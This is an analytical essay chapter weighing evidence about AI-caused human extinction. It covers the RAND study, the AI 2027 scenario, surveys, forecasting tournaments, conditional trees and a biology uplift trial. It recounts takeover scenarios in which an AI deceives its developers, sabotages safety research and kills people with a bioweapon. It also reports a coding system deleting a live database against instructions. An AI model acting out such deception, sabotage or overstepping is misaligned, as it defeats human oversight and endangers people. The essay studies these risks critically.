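The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, thinks RAND studied the wrong step. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, posted a month after the study, it argues that people who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory calculates that Germany gained control of the country by killing about 0.01% of its people. It argues that an AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction, if that were its goal, "by any means and over any timespan".

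This is a serious objection to using RAND's findings as reassurance. The probability of extinction from AI has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(control lost) × P(extinction given control lost) + P(control kept) × P(extinction given control kept)

RAND's findings mostly concern the last of these four factors. For example, communities that isolate themselves from a pandemic are much safer if nobody rules them. Suppose there is a 4% chance that humans permanently lose control, and a 50% chance that they die out if they do. The chance of extinction would then be at least 2%, even if RAND had proved that an AI could never kill everyone while humans were still in charge.

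Two of RAND's requirements still apply despite the objection. An AI in control of the world would already have the physical systems and wouldn't need to hide. But it would still need a reason to kill everyone, or at least no reason to keep them alive. It would also need to be able to run without people, which would be much easier to achieve with more time.

The Dutch example is less persuasive than it first appears. The figure of 0.01% leaves out the soldiers who died in the invasion, and the Dutch gave in because a large army was already in their country and could bomb more cities. An AI would first need some equivalent of that army. The occupation also lasted only five years, because people outside the Netherlands kept fighting. The Observatory has unlimited time only if nobody is left who could take back control. However, the occupiers murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews,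 which supports the claim that control makes killing easier.

The greater difficulty is that the Observatory replaces a question researchers can partly answer with one they mostly can't. RAND could count warheads, whereas the Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate the media, or hack banks and hire people with the money, but doesn't describe a path from there to control of the world. It admits that all this is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it.

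One reader asked for a concrete example. Another complained that the reply changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone. The Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can order part of it to kill the rest, and that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

RAND has examined loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. So the Observatory is right that losing control could come before extinction, but it has not shown how likely that is.

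### How AI 2027 reached its ending

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes one way humans could lose control. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses each AI system it builds to speed up research on the next. By early 2026 its software research is running 50% faster than it would without AI. In February 2027 China steals one of its best systems, so OpenBrain feels it can't slow down. In March it runs 200,000 copies of a new system that together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Bottlenecks elsewhere limit the research speedup to a factor of four, but by the end of the year AI is far better than people at every mental task.

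Eli Lifland summarises the rest in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP interview released in August 2026 but apparently recorded some months earlier. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it safe, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. If they don't, the AI designs successors that share its goals rather than ours. Robots build more robots, and by 2030 humans approve decisions without really making them. The AI then kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

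This ending closely matches RAND's list of requirements. The AI deceives its developers, gains a robot economy and, as Lifland puts it, is "not in a rush", because it first makes sure that it can survive on its own. Vermeer's team worked backward to a list of what an AI would need, while *AI 2027* works forward to a world in which an AI has those things. Lifland and Vermeer could agree on nearly everything about the final step and still disagree about whether anyone will build the robots, or how soon.

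The authors say they did not plan this ending. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and continued until the story ended. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people.

Their account is believable, but it can't be checked without the discarded drafts. Their claim is also weaker because they started again knowing where the first version had ended. People who write a scenario forward from the present also bring their expectations to it. Larsen had worked at Soares's institute, so it would have been surprising if he had helped write a story in which AI turned out to be harmless.

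Lifland acknowledges that the authors had a lot of choice about what to include. He says that if they had picked the most likely event at every point, too little would have happened. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. In any given month, most likely none happens, but over three years there is a 67% chance of at least one. A realistic story should therefore include some unlikely events, and the authors have to decide which. Lifland thinks they probably included too few.

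The group more or less fixed in advance when the important part of the story would happen, though they may not have fixed the catastrophe itself. When they began writing in early 2024, 2027 was roughly the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, for AI that could do nearly all human work. By the time they published, his median had moved to a later year. Lifland says they mostly kept 2027 because changing it would have meant rewriting a great deal, and all of them still saw it as at least close to the most likely single year.

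### The hopeful branch

Lifland and his coauthors worked backward for only one part of the scenario, the branch in which humanity survives. They wrote it after finishing the catastrophic version, to show a more hopeful ending from roughly the same starting point, and it went through several drafts. Lifland describes this as asking what the world would look like if things went well.

In the hopeful branch, the committee slows the company down, and the researchers switch to a safer way of building AI. They have only a few months to test it, but it works. The United States and China make a deal, as they do in the other branch, but this time the American AI acts in humans' interests. Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier than it should, and says a few people may still end up with far too much power.

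The authors first tried to write a good ending that would work even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but they couldn't find political events that seemed realistic and would allow enough time.

As with the banks' models, a failed search for a way to survive is weak evidence that none exists, unless the search would have found a realistic one if there were one. This search started inside a story with a stolen AI, a close race with China and a very fast takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating programming to far surpassing people). An author who started with slower progress might have found several. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's list of ways to survive includes scientific barriers and a ban, which don't arise here because either would have stopped the story before the committee met.

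The second branch also had a purpose unrelated to forecasting. Lifland says he and his coauthors worried that readers would think them too confident if they published only one ending. They considered the catastrophic ending more likely.

### Farhadi, Marcus and titotal

Ali Farhadi, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told The New York Times that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence or on how AI was really developing. According to the scenario's notes, the forecast up to the end of 2026 is substantially better grounded than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The later part depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which the notes describe as much less predictable. They estimate that the progress assigned to 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from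 ten weeks to five years. Farhadi's criticism is about right for this later part, in which everyone dies, but too sweeping for the forecast up to the end of 2026.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction. It does read like fiction. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it engaging, and the authors say that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours."

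Lifland replies that each added detail makes the story less likely to come true but gives critics something definite to dispute. For example, he and his coauthors had to choose specific goals for the AI, and he thinks the ones they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. It would be unfair to multiply that by the chance of every other detail and conclude that the risk is close to zero, because many other goals could lead to the same ending. Readers should instead ask how likely the main events are, such as a very fast takeoff or an AI that deceives its developers. Unfortunately, the details make the story convincing, as they did for the forecasters in Istanbul.

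The most damaging criticism came in June 2025 from a forum author who writes as titotal. The scenario's authors had published a separate mathematical model to support their dates. It relied partly on the *time horizon*, the length of the longest tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability. Length is measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR, a group that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons for coding tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. In the model, each doubling could take less time than the one before.

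titotal objected that a curve of this kind shoots up to infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time. The time needed for n doublings is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

which never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings there are. An AI that can do one-hour tasks needs 11 doublings to reach tasks of about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, and gets there in 27 months. An AI that can manage only three or four seconds of work needs 21 doublings and gets there in 36 months. It starts a thousand times further back and arrives less than a year later. With a steady four-month doubling time, it would arrive more than three years later.

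A forecast that hardly depends on AI's current abilities isn't well grounded in data about them. The reason given for the accelerating curve is that someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. This may well be true, but it doesn't determine how much less time each doubling should take. Lifland acknowledges that a significant change to this number can greatly affect the forecast.

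The authors accepted some of the criticisms. In July 2025 they reported that changes to the model had moved its median about a year and a half later, and in December they replaced a mistakenly generated curve with one that the model actually produced. Lifland still thinks titotal was too dismissive of the whole exercise. He also credits another critic, Peter Johnson, with finding problems earlier.

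Neither titotal's critique nor the corrections changed the scenario much, because it had never depended closely on the timelines model. Lifland says the group did most of its timelines work late in the project and used it mainly to explain their reasoning. But they estimated computing power early and put those estimates straight into the scenario. The model therefore had less to do with the choice of 2027 than a reader might assume.

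Kokotajlo and Lifland have since changed their forecasts. When they published, Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task was 2028. By the time of the interview it was about 2030, although he still gave a 20% chance of such AI arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's median was around 2035. He added that recent models might bring these dates forward again.

### Grading the first year

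Many of the scenario's early predictions are numerical, so they can be checked. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked them in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted. For instance, if the scenario had a test score rising steadily by 20 points over a period and it rose by 13, that would be 65% of the predicted pace.

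The score depends on how the predictions are averaged. The LessWrong version of the post gives 58% to 66% when it combines categories of predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the post treats this as a worse measure. Leading with the less flattering number counts in the authors' favour, although it would be better if someone else had done the grading.

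AI's effect on the speed of AI research was one of the hardest things to grade. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for early 2025. AI had become more helpful over the year, but the project had also concluded that AI was less helpful at the start than it once thought. It suggested that this arguably made the grade too harsh. The grading stopped at the end of 2025, so it left out models released early the next year.

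The authors later raised their estimate to about 75% of the scenario's pace, and in August 2026 they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The table shows when takeoff, which the scenario spreads over 2027, would happen at each pace. It only stretches the scenario's timeline, starting from publication in April 2025.

| Pace compared with the scenario | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
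| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The bottom row matches the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in February. They didn't treat these dates as their forecast, since they expected growth in computing power and the number of human researchers to slow, which would delay takeoff unless AI made up the difference.

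Being off by a third in the first year is not bad for a forecast of this kind, and the later estimates are better. But the grades are evidence about speed and the early steps, not about which ending is more likely, because the two branches are identical until late 2027. A reader who expects the hopeful ending and one who expects the catastrophic ending made the same predictions for 2025, so by Bayes' rule nothing that happened that year should move either toward the other's view.

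Kokotajlo's record has the same limit. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he also wrote forward. *AI 2027* says this scenario anticipated AI systems that reason in written steps, broad controls on exports of AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that someone who didn't check the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander was introducing his own project, and people tend to remember the one scenario from 2021 that proved accurate. Still, the result is better than most forecasters could show. But Kokotajlo's scenario stopped before AI became powerful enough to kill anyone, so it can't show that he is good at forecasting catastrophes.

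*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that we should not test by experiment whether AI could cause extinction unless we already know that it couldn't. Even gathering indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. Researchers can still check the earlier steps in a scenario. If advanced systems never try to sabotage safety research, for example, the catastrophic branch of *AI 2027* becomes less likely. But no result short of catastrophe would confirm the final step, in which the AI uses its power to kill people.

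### Twelve scenarios out of 130 works

RAND's study and *AI 2027* belong to a large literature. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments. They looked for passages that narrated the events leading to an outcome or argued in detail how an AI could cause it. They found 40 scenarios in which people lost control of AI, and judged only 12 of them concrete.

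Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two others involve engineered pandemics, and two involve the disruption of essential infrastructure. The remaining four concern war, a cyberattack, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

Stix and colleagues called a scenario concrete if it described the outcome in enough detail for them to estimate the economic damage. A scenario in which everyone dies could pass this test with little argument for how it happens, because the cost of losing everything is relatively easy to calculate, while a carefully argued path to a vague political crisis would fail. They put the cost of losing everything at about $550 trillion, and acknowledge that their method may favour extinction scenarios for this reason. The test does not measure how likely the steps are, and they explicitly decline to say how likely any scenario is, so these figures do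 not show that a third of realistic scenarios end in extinction.

They plotted the 12 scenarios on a chart with one axis for severity and another for persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop the harm. A huge blackout caused by an AI, for example, would be severe but not persistent if engineers could end it in an hour. Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so both axes use the same estimate of economic damage, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100. Damage of about $1.4 billion, which the US government would treat as a national-level event after adjusting for inflation, scores 62.

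The count also can't show that many people independently reached the same conclusion. Carlsmith's report and *AI 2027* both appear on the chart, and Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report when he was starting out in the field. Authors who read each other's work tend to imagine similar endings. Stix and colleagues also chose works that discussed the implications of future AI progress, including abilities that could undermine human control, so stories in which AI turns out to be useful but unremarkable were unlikely to be included.

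The Playbook is more useful for settling what people mean by losing control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as any case in which humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this has arguably happened already, since a coding system has deleted a company's live database after someone told it not to change anything. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control, which excludes such incidents. The Existential Risk Observatory needs this stricter definition, and even under it, only the most extreme cases would give an AI the unlimited time its argument depends on.

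Stix and colleagues reserve the term "strict loss of control" for outcomes as severe and permanent as extinction. They place "bounded" losses, which do great damage but which people can eventually contain, between these and minor failures. They argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, because even a well-designed AI may occasionally malfunction. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year is more likely than not to happen within 69 years. But most of those threats could be bounded, and it is much easier to be right that something will happen eventually than that it will happen in 2027.

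## What surveys and forecasting tournaments add

Stix and colleagues declined to say how likely any of their scenarios was. Many others have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but their estimates vary widely. The highest that Axios collected in September 2026 was 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

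Some people who give probabilities of an AI catastrophe mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Famous people are a poor sample of researchers, since some of them are famous for their opinions. A survey can put the same question to thousands of researchers, and a tournament can reward people for thinking hard about it. But neither gives them new evidence about whether an AI could trick a laboratory worker or whether a virus would spread. Averaging their guesses helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

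### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

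AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median had doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median can double without a large shift in opinion, because people like round numbers, and when about half of them say 10% or more, a few changes of mind can move it from 5% to 10%.

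Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations got a response. If 51% of respondents would put the risk at 10% or more, but only 20% of non-respondents would, the share among everyone invited would be 23%. Nobody knows whether non-respondents were more or less worried. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled from.

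Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the speakers began, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend an event about the danger, which probably explains much of the difference.

### What the wording does

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though AI could also cause such an outcome in other ways. The forecasters in Istanbul made the same kind of mistake, and in both cases different people answered each version.

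The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, found a far larger effect among members of the public. People who expressed the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. The odds version seems to have included examples of very rare events, which may have lowered the answers. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

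Questions about dates have a similar problem. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

Other surveys produce high probabilities because they use a low threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large.

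Averages also leave out people who give no estimate because they think nobody can know, which may be the most defensible answer. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60% to 80%, while others said the evidence was very weak. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes another group who said they knew too little to give an estimate.

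### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, whose experts had given incompatible futures probabilities adding up to more than 100%, helped to organise it. The 169 participants were 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-range questions about politics and economics. (A summary by Hadshar and the institute swaps the two totals, but it also lists answers from 88 superforecasters.)

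Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters and score better the closer they come. The idea is that careful people who have no better way to predict each other's answers will try to find the true one.

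The table shows the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
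| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Months of argument, with financial rewards for persuasiveness, hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they can't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

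There are also more ordinary explanations. Some participants said later that they were worn out by the time the two groups met, and that comment threads were a bad place to settle complicated questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement in which many people worry about AI, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to the idea of extinction.

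The two groups disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do, rather than when it would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between them narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold.

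The teams wrote down much the same paths and objections as the published scenarios, from engineered diseases to the difficulty of killing people in remote places. Someone persuaded by Larsen's story will give a higher estimate, so that estimate isn't independent support for the story.

### What the first results showed

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about tests of language models, the superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

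Each of these four results alone favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of only two to four. If the results were independent, Bayes' rule would combine these factors into odds of about 65 to 1, but all four happened largely because language models improved faster than most people expected.

The experts did not have this advantage on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

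Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, though it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. This doesn't mean we should use such rules to forecast extinction, because a prediction of no change would be right every year until extinction happened.

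The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on these questions with their view of the long-range risks, and found correlations close to zero for AI and for the other dangers. We therefore can't settle the dispute over extinction by siding with whoever has forecast better so far. The test is weak, because the questions covered only about three years and few of them concerned AI.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

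The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should disregard all these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that anyone who wants a sceptic to accept a probability needs comparable past cases, a tested theory or a good forecasting record.

Car insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a *reference class*. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these helps much in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

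Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid will hit the Earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has an equivalent model of how companies and governments will handle advanced AI.

That leaves the forecaster's record, which is a weak test of how well she estimates very small probabilities. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster loses more points the lower the probability she gave to what happened. Suppose a disaster has a one in a million chance, and she says 1%. If it doesn't happen, she loses only about 0.01 points for an estimate 10,000 times too high. She loses about 0.15 more points if she says 60% instead of 70% for an ordinary event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate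 that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who never goes below 1% but is otherwise perfect. With the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

They also argue that the estimates are probably too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a good political principle, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low. Their advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts, if anyone, looks weaker now that the two groups have proved equally accurate.

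### Deciding without a number

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him, since their complaint is about using these particular probabilities to make policy. It is harder to say what a government should do instead.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event with no reference class.

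Officials who decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost are implicitly judging how likely the catastrophe is, even if they never state a probability. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. If a government simply compares costs with benefits, the safeguard is worth buying whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.002%. Officials who accept these figures but decide the safeguard isn't worth the money are treating the chance as lower than that.

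Very rough estimates can be enough for some decisions. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% would both justify this safeguard. Neither would justify a $10 trillion pause in AI development with the same effect, which would require a chance of catastrophe above 20%. The disagreement would matter for a $500 billion measure, which would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 1%. Despite their different estimates, both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing extinction.

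Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist. But a government that rejects every measure that would be worthwhile only if the risk were substantial is in effect assuming that the risk is small.

Another reader pointed out that someone deciding whether to deflect asteroids needs to know the risk if nobody does anything, but for AI there is no obvious version of doing nothing, because companies already try to make their products controllable. A forecaster who says 3% may be assuming a great deal of future safety work or hardly any, and a more precise estimate wouldn't show which. Survey designers can partly fix this by specifying the policy. The 272 experts who rated 24 risks put 18 of them above 10% under business as usual, and five above 10% in a future with practical safeguards.

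### Conditional trees

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time for it to be useful, and the tournament's short-range questions were a weak substitute. On at least some of them, worried and unworried participants expected the same thing to happen by 2030, so the answers couldn't show who was right about 2100. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by working backward from extinction.

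Interviewers spoke with 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance of extinction, meaning that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 by 2100. The interviewer then usually asked for an event by around 2030 that would make this more likely, followed by stronger warning signs by about 2050 and 2070. Each event needed at least a 10% chance of happening, but interviewees could assume that the earlier events had happened. For each event, the interviewee re-estimated the chance of extinction, assuming the event had occurred.

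Question writers then turned the events into 75 questions precise enough to resolve later. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done any of several things to people in some country, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters answered all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. They then spent around 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

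Those two answers, together with the forecaster's overall estimate, determine how likely she should think extinction is if the event *doesn't* happen.

One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of a yes on the question about assets and voting at 0.5%. A yes would raise the forecaster's estimate of extinction to 10%. Since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, half of the estimated risk came from futures in which the event happened. If 2030 passes without the event, the estimate should fall by about half.

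McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much a forecaster would expect to learn from the answer. If an answer changes the estimate from p to q, the amount learned is

q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

They averaged this over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, and divided it by the most anyone could learn, which is what the forecaster would learn from finding out whether extinction happens:

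−p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

The superforecaster with the 0.1% estimate gets a score of 25%. An event scores badly if it is almost impossible or would hardly change the forecaster's mind. The table compares some of the superforecasters' average scores with those for popular questions from forecasting websites.

| Question | Where it came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
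| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting or moving freely | Interviews | 3.55% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be cheap to make | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI's "superalignment" safety project succeeds | Websites | 0.28% |
| By 2030, an AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet | Websites | 0.27% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is encouraging, but the result depends on eight people. Excluding the superforecaster with the 25% score would lower the average for the second question in the table to about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions on the shortlist was statistically significant.

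The method makes forecasters say what would reassure them as well as what would alarm them, which critics had asked Yudkowsky and Soares to do. A small group of experts, who on average put the chance of extinction at about 17%, considered whether developers would have to shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it had sought power. Their estimates would fall by about 40% if no such shutdown happened by then.

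The same event can also move forecasters in opposite directions. If nobody had built an AI that was both as capable as a human and reliably well behaved by 2070, the worried experts would raise their estimates by half, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters would take this as a sign that nobody had built an AI that capable at all.

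Thinking through the trees may have changed some forecasts. Seven of the superforecasters later considered every combination of four events, and two of them gave estimates of extinction about four times as high as in the earlier survey. They may have been responding to several months of AI news, or to imagining the disasters in detail, as Carroll's students did with an election.

The highest-scoring question is a poor early warning because a million people would have to die before anyone learned much from it. Questions about events that could happen by 2030 are more useful, and a government could agree in advance to act if one of those events occurred. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasting. All the scores depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which the institute hopes to check in 2030. Participants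 in its tournament barely changed their minds in four months of argument.

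## What trials, tests and incidents show about single steps

Forecasters can already learn something about individual steps on a path to catastrophe. In some scenarios a person makes a virus with an AI's help, and in others an AI breaks into computers or defies its developers. Researchers can test parts of these scenarios in a laboratory or a simulation, and sometimes a step happens by accident.

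### Novices in a virus laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting the kind of work needed to make a virus. A program randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the newest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Because the assignment was random, a large enough difference between the groups would be good evidence of *uplift*, the increase in a person's success at a task from using an AI system.

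The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They worked separately on five tasks, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't show that the AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

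The result is still some evidence against a large effect. It is about 2.6 times as likely if the models made no difference as it is if they doubled the success rate, and about seven times as likely as it is if they tripled it. These ratios assume that the success rate without AI takes whatever value fits best. Someone who began by thinking no effect and a doubling were equally likely would now, by Bayes' rule, give the doubling a 28% chance.

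Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from hindering people to more than doubling their success. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for caution, but other results also suggest modest help. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked.

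Before the results came in, subject-matter experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they overestimated both groups. Their poor forecasts of a few months of ordinary laboratory work are a reason for caution when using expert judgment to fill in the virus step of a scenario.

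The trial covered only part of the step. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work. Nobody had to combine the tasks into a complete project or make anything dangerous. The trial is also more relevant to stories in which a novice uses AI as a tutor than to Larsen's. If the person his AI tricks is a trained laboratory worker, whether the AI can deceive a professional matters far more than how much AI helps beginners.

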